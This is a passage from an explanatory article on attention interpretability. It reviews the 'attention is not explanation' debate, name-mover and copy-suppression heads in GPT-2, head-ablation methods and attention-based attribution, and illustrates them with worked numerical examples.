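In the averaging model, each word's vector came from that word alone, so part of the agreement between attention weights and gradients is built in. With the attention weights fixed, a word's gradient is its weight times a factor that depends on the word, so a larger weight produces a larger gradient. In a BiLSTM, each word's vector also contains information about the other words, and Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing lowered the correlations.

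Jain and Wallace also changed the weights while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One movie review got a score of 0.01, so the model was almost certain it was negative. The original weights highlighted the word "waste". Shuffling them at random typically moved the score by only 0.006, and Jain and Wallace found other weights that highlighted "was" and still gave a score of 0.01. For many texts in every dataset, they found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. The main exception was hospital notes about patients with diabetes, where changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words strongly indicate the disease.

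Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, but a trained model computes its weights for all texts with the same parameters, so they had not shown that any model would produce the altered weights. The search was also easy, because an average review in one dataset had 179 words, and many sets of 179 weights can give the same single score. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that the weights can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

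To test whether the models needed attention at all, the researchers trained versions whose weights were always split evenly. On a dataset of posts about hockey or baseball, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.942 to 0.934. The same dataset had the lowest gradient correlations in the earlier work, 0.08 and 0.13. The weights were therefore a poor guide to importance on a task where the model hardly depended on them.

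Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained an adversary, a complete model, to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention weights. On long movie reviews, one adversary matched the original's accuracy with weights that differed by 0.41 out of a possible 0.69. Such models therefore exist, but keeping the predictions the same restricted their weights more than the search on separate texts had suggested.

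In a further test, they gave several sets of weights to a simple model that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. The adversary in this table is a version whose weights differed more from the original's.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
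| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model on all four datasets, so they must have held information about which words were useful. On both review datasets, the adversary's weights were worse than an even split. This is good evidence that trained weights aren't arbitrary, but not that they correctly explain each prediction.

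In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) describes the debate as still open and recounts a later objection to using these correlations as evidence. A low correlation with gradients counts against attention only if gradients measure importance almost correctly, and Neely and colleagues found in 2021 that several measures of importance correlated poorly with each other.

Reviewers also disagree about how well attention weights indicated a token's importance in another 2019 study, by Serrano and Smith. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), removing tokens with high attention often had minimal impact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues write that the weights did predict the effect of zeroing them, but less well than gradients did.

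### What carries over to transformers?

Transformers don't compute their predictions directly from one weighted average, as the 2019 models did, so there is less reason to expect a single head's weights to match the importance of the tokens. Mixing is also a problem in transformers, from the second layer on.

The objection to altered weights also applies, because an edited attention pattern may be impossible for the head to produce. A language model outputs probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens, so it is harder to change the weights without affecting the output. But if a researcher tracks only one number, such as the difference between the scores of two names, many patterns may again give the same result.

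In the running example, the even-split test gives all four positions a weight of 0.25, which changes the head's output from (0.634, 0) to (0.95, 0), a vector in the same direction but 50% longer. The test is easy to extend to the model's prediction. If the prediction barely changes when an even split replaces a head's weights, then the head's uneven weighting can't explain the prediction, however large one token's share is.

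### Equal shares with opposite effects

In its last step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Let u be the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of one particular token. If we ignore the rescaling before this step, the direct effect of position j on that logit, through one head, is

a_ij (v_j · u)

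The weight can't be negative, so the sign of the effect comes entirely from the projected value, which an attention pattern doesn't show.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports heads in GPT-2 small that attend similarly but have opposite effects. It uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Three "name-mover" heads in the late layers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name and raised its logit. The more attention a name received, the more these heads wrote in its direction, with a correlation above 0.81.

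Wang and colleagues also calculated what each head would write if it gave all its attention to a name. For the name movers, that name was among the five tokens with the highest logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the "negative name movers", also attended to names but lowered their logits. Reversing the sign of what these heads wrote put the name in the top five in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head. A name mover's share is therefore a good guide to how strongly it promotes a name, but the same share in a negative name mover indicates that the head lowers the name's logit.

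*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one of the negative heads in more detail. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict that "love" will come again. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. A large share on "love" therefore indicates that earlier layers were already predicting the word again, and that this head is making the repetition less likely.

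The behaviour is very general. McDougall and colleagues calculated how the head would change every logit if it attended to a single token. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. In ordinary web text, the same was true in 78% of the cases where the head's attention to a token was large. When they removed everything the head did except copy suppression, 77% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

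The presence of "love" causes both the mistaken prediction and its suppression, so whether the word mattered to the prediction of "war" depends on which effect one means. Deleting it would remove both effects, and the total change might be small even if each effect is large.

### Two ways to remove a token from a head

Setting a token's weight to zero after softmax has the same effect on a head's output as setting the token's projected value to zero. Masking the token before softmax also increases the other weights, as described earlier.

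| Change to the example | BOS | Anna | met | Ben | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.610 | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.083 | (0.634, 0) |
| Zero BOS after softmax | 0 | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.083 | (0.756, 0) |
| Mask BOS before softmax | – | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 | (1.940, 0) |
| Zero "Anna" after softmax | 0.610 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 | (−0.039, 0) |
| Mask "Anna" before softmax | 0.787 | – | 0.107 | 0.107 | (−0.051, 0) |

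The two methods give nearly the same output for "Anna" but very different outputs for BOS. The difference depends on the removed token's share a, because masking also divides the output by 1 − a. This division lengthens the output by about 1% when the share is 1%, but makes it 100 times as long when the share is 99%.

A token can therefore matter even if the head copies nothing from it. If the projected value of BOS were zero, zeroing its weight would have no effect, but masking it would still make the head's output 2.57 times as long, because its share of the attention would go to the other tokens.

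Neither method is always right. After zeroing, the remaining weights sum to 0.39, which can't happen in a standard softmax head. After masking, they sum to one again, but a head that was almost inactive may now output a large vector. A study that reports only that it "removed attention" to a sink could have used either method.

### Removing a whole head

To find out whether a head matters, researchers often remove its entire output. The simplest method is to set the output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results. They point out that later components may rely on the head's average output, so zeros are not a neutral replacement. They instead replaced the output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is correct but keeps other information, such as the fact that the head is writing a name.

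Other heads may also compensate for the removed head. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, "backup" heads that didn't normally copy the name began to do so. McDougall and colleagues found that once the name movers stopped promoting a name, the negative heads also attended to it less and suppressed it less. This accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads in that task. The drop in performance after removing a head can therefore understate how much the head contributed.

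One remedy is to remove the head while holding the later attention patterns fixed at their normal values. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports that this gave results similar to ordinary removal. But in an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues found that when they froze the other heads' patterns, they could get the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. Freezing the patterns gives a better estimate of what a head contributed in the original run, while ordinary removal shows how the model would behave without the head.

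*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) lists further requirements, based on tests of single heads in GPT-2 small. One is to check exactly what the code removes. For example, after a layer's output matrix is applied, every entry mixes the results of all the heads, so zeroing some entries at that point would remove part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's.

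The measure also has to be sensitive enough to detect the effect. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the correct name's logit was higher than the other name's by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. If removing a head reduced that lead to 0.5, the odds would fall to about 1.6 to 1, but the model would still rank the correct name higher, so its accuracy wouldn't change. Finally, removing the head should have a larger effect than removing comparable heads, on texts that the researcher didn't use to select the head. If someone tests all 144 heads and reports the one with the largest effect, part of that effect is likely to be luck.

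Even strong evidence that a head affects a prediction doesn't show that the token it attends to was important. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked heads in the Pythia language models by how much removing them changed the probability of the correct token. Many of the top heads, especially early in training, attended to the first token from every position. The study excluded heads whose attention to the first token increased at every query position as the model acquired the ability being studied. Excluding them is reasonable when looking for heads that learn to attend elsewhere, but the remaining heads are not a complete list of those that matter.

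### Why did the head attend there?

Removing a token or a head doesn't explain how the head chose where to attend. Kamath and colleagues approach this question by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each vector in the residual stream as a sum of a small number of features. In a standard head, a score is a dot product of two linear transformations of these vectors, so it can be multiplied out:

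s_ij = sum over all pairs (f, g) of x_f y_g m_fg + remaining terms

Here x_f is the strength of feature f at the query position, y_g is the strength of feature g at the key position, and m_fg is a number that depends on the head's query and key matrices. The remaining terms cover constants and anything the features don't capture.

Suppose that in the running example a "looking for a name" feature at "Ben" and a "name" feature at "Anna" together contribute 1.5 to the score of "Anna", and everything else contributes −0.5. Without this pair, the score would fall from 1 to −0.5 and the share of "Anna" from 22.5% to 6.1%, so the pair accounts for much of the attention to "Anna". But if BOS scored 0 instead of 2, the share of "Anna" would be 47.5%, even though every feature pair contributed the same amount to her score. The method explains a score, but explaining a share also requires the scores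 of the competing positions. Kamath and colleagues can calculate these too, but they say they still have to look for important competition by hand.

They also measure how much each head contributes to the link between a feature at one position and a next-layer feature at another. They multiply the head's attention weight by the strengths of the two features and by a measure of how strongly the head's value and output matrices turn the first feature into the second. A head with a large attention weight can therefore contribute little, or negatively, to a particular link.

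In one example, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" They found "concordance" heads that attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and "discordance" heads that attend there when they don't. The concordance heads help produce "Yes" and the discordance heads help produce "No", so strong attention to "banana" can support either answer.

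To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is stronger evidence than a removal test would give, because the explanation predicted both where the attention would move and how the answer would change. They call their account of these heads preliminary, and they don't know how many kinds of agreement the heads can detect.

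### Can attention weights predict causal effects?

Removing tokens one at a time is slow, so there is a practical reason to ask whether attention weights can predict the results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on three recent models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. For each piece of the context, they added up the weights that a head gave to its tokens and averaged the total over the tokens of the model's response. They then combined the heads:

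predicted influence = sum over all heads of (coefficient of the head × attention to the piece)

To learn the coefficients, they ran each of 2,000 texts 32 times, masking a random selection of about half the tokens each time. They then chose the coefficients that best predicted how the masking changed the probability of the original response.

Averaging the heads equally worked poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, but learned coefficients worked well. Coefficients learned from general instructions did about as well as those learned from the task itself. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a football player's field goals, the head with the highest coefficient attended to the distances of his kicks. The head with the coefficient closest to zero attended to seemingly unrelated words.

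Attention weights in current models therefore contain information about causal effects, but using it requires knowing which heads to trust, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned from interventions. Their formula also allows negative coefficients, which a raw average can't represent and which could suit heads like the negative name movers. These findings also fit the removal tests of Cunningham and Cirone, where attention weight alone was the worst of four ways to rank tokens other than sinks.

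A method can predict removal effects well and still miss a token that the model used. Suppose a text states the answer twice and either statement is enough. Removing one has no effect, so a leave-one-out test would give both an importance of zero. If the test instead removes random halves of the text, the other statement is missing half the time, so each gets half of the full effect on average. A token's measured importance therefore depends on what else is missing when it is removed.

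*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses a similar approach for a model that reasons about images. For each head, it averages the attention from a passage of reasoning to each region of the image, then uses these averages to predict what would happen if the region were blocked. The study collects the averages only from examples where the model's final answer was correct, so the predictions would need a separate check on wrong answers, which are often the ones a user most wants explained.

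### What a weight can support on its own

A small share is better evidence of a token's effect than a large one. Suppose a token has a share of 0.1%, and its projected value is at a distance of 10 from the head's output. By the deletion formula given earlier, masking the token moves the output by only about 0.01. A researcher who knows roughly how long the projected values are can therefore use a tiny share to rule out a large direct effect on that head's output, without an intervention. The token could still affect the prediction through other heads or other positions.

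A token can have a large share and no effect on the prediction. If the token's projected value equals the head's output, masking the token leaves that output unchanged, even if its share is 99%. If masking does change the output, the weight doesn't indicate whether later layers use the change, or whether the change makes the predicted token more or less likely.

To claim that "Anna" mattered to the prediction, a researcher should mask "Anna" throughout the model and check that this changes the prediction more than masking comparable tokens does. To claim that it mattered through one particular head, the researcher should remove "Anna" from that head alone and measure the prediction again, once with the later attention patterns free to change and once with them fixed. If the effect appears only when those patterns are fixed, the head passed on something useful, but other heads can make up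 for its loss.
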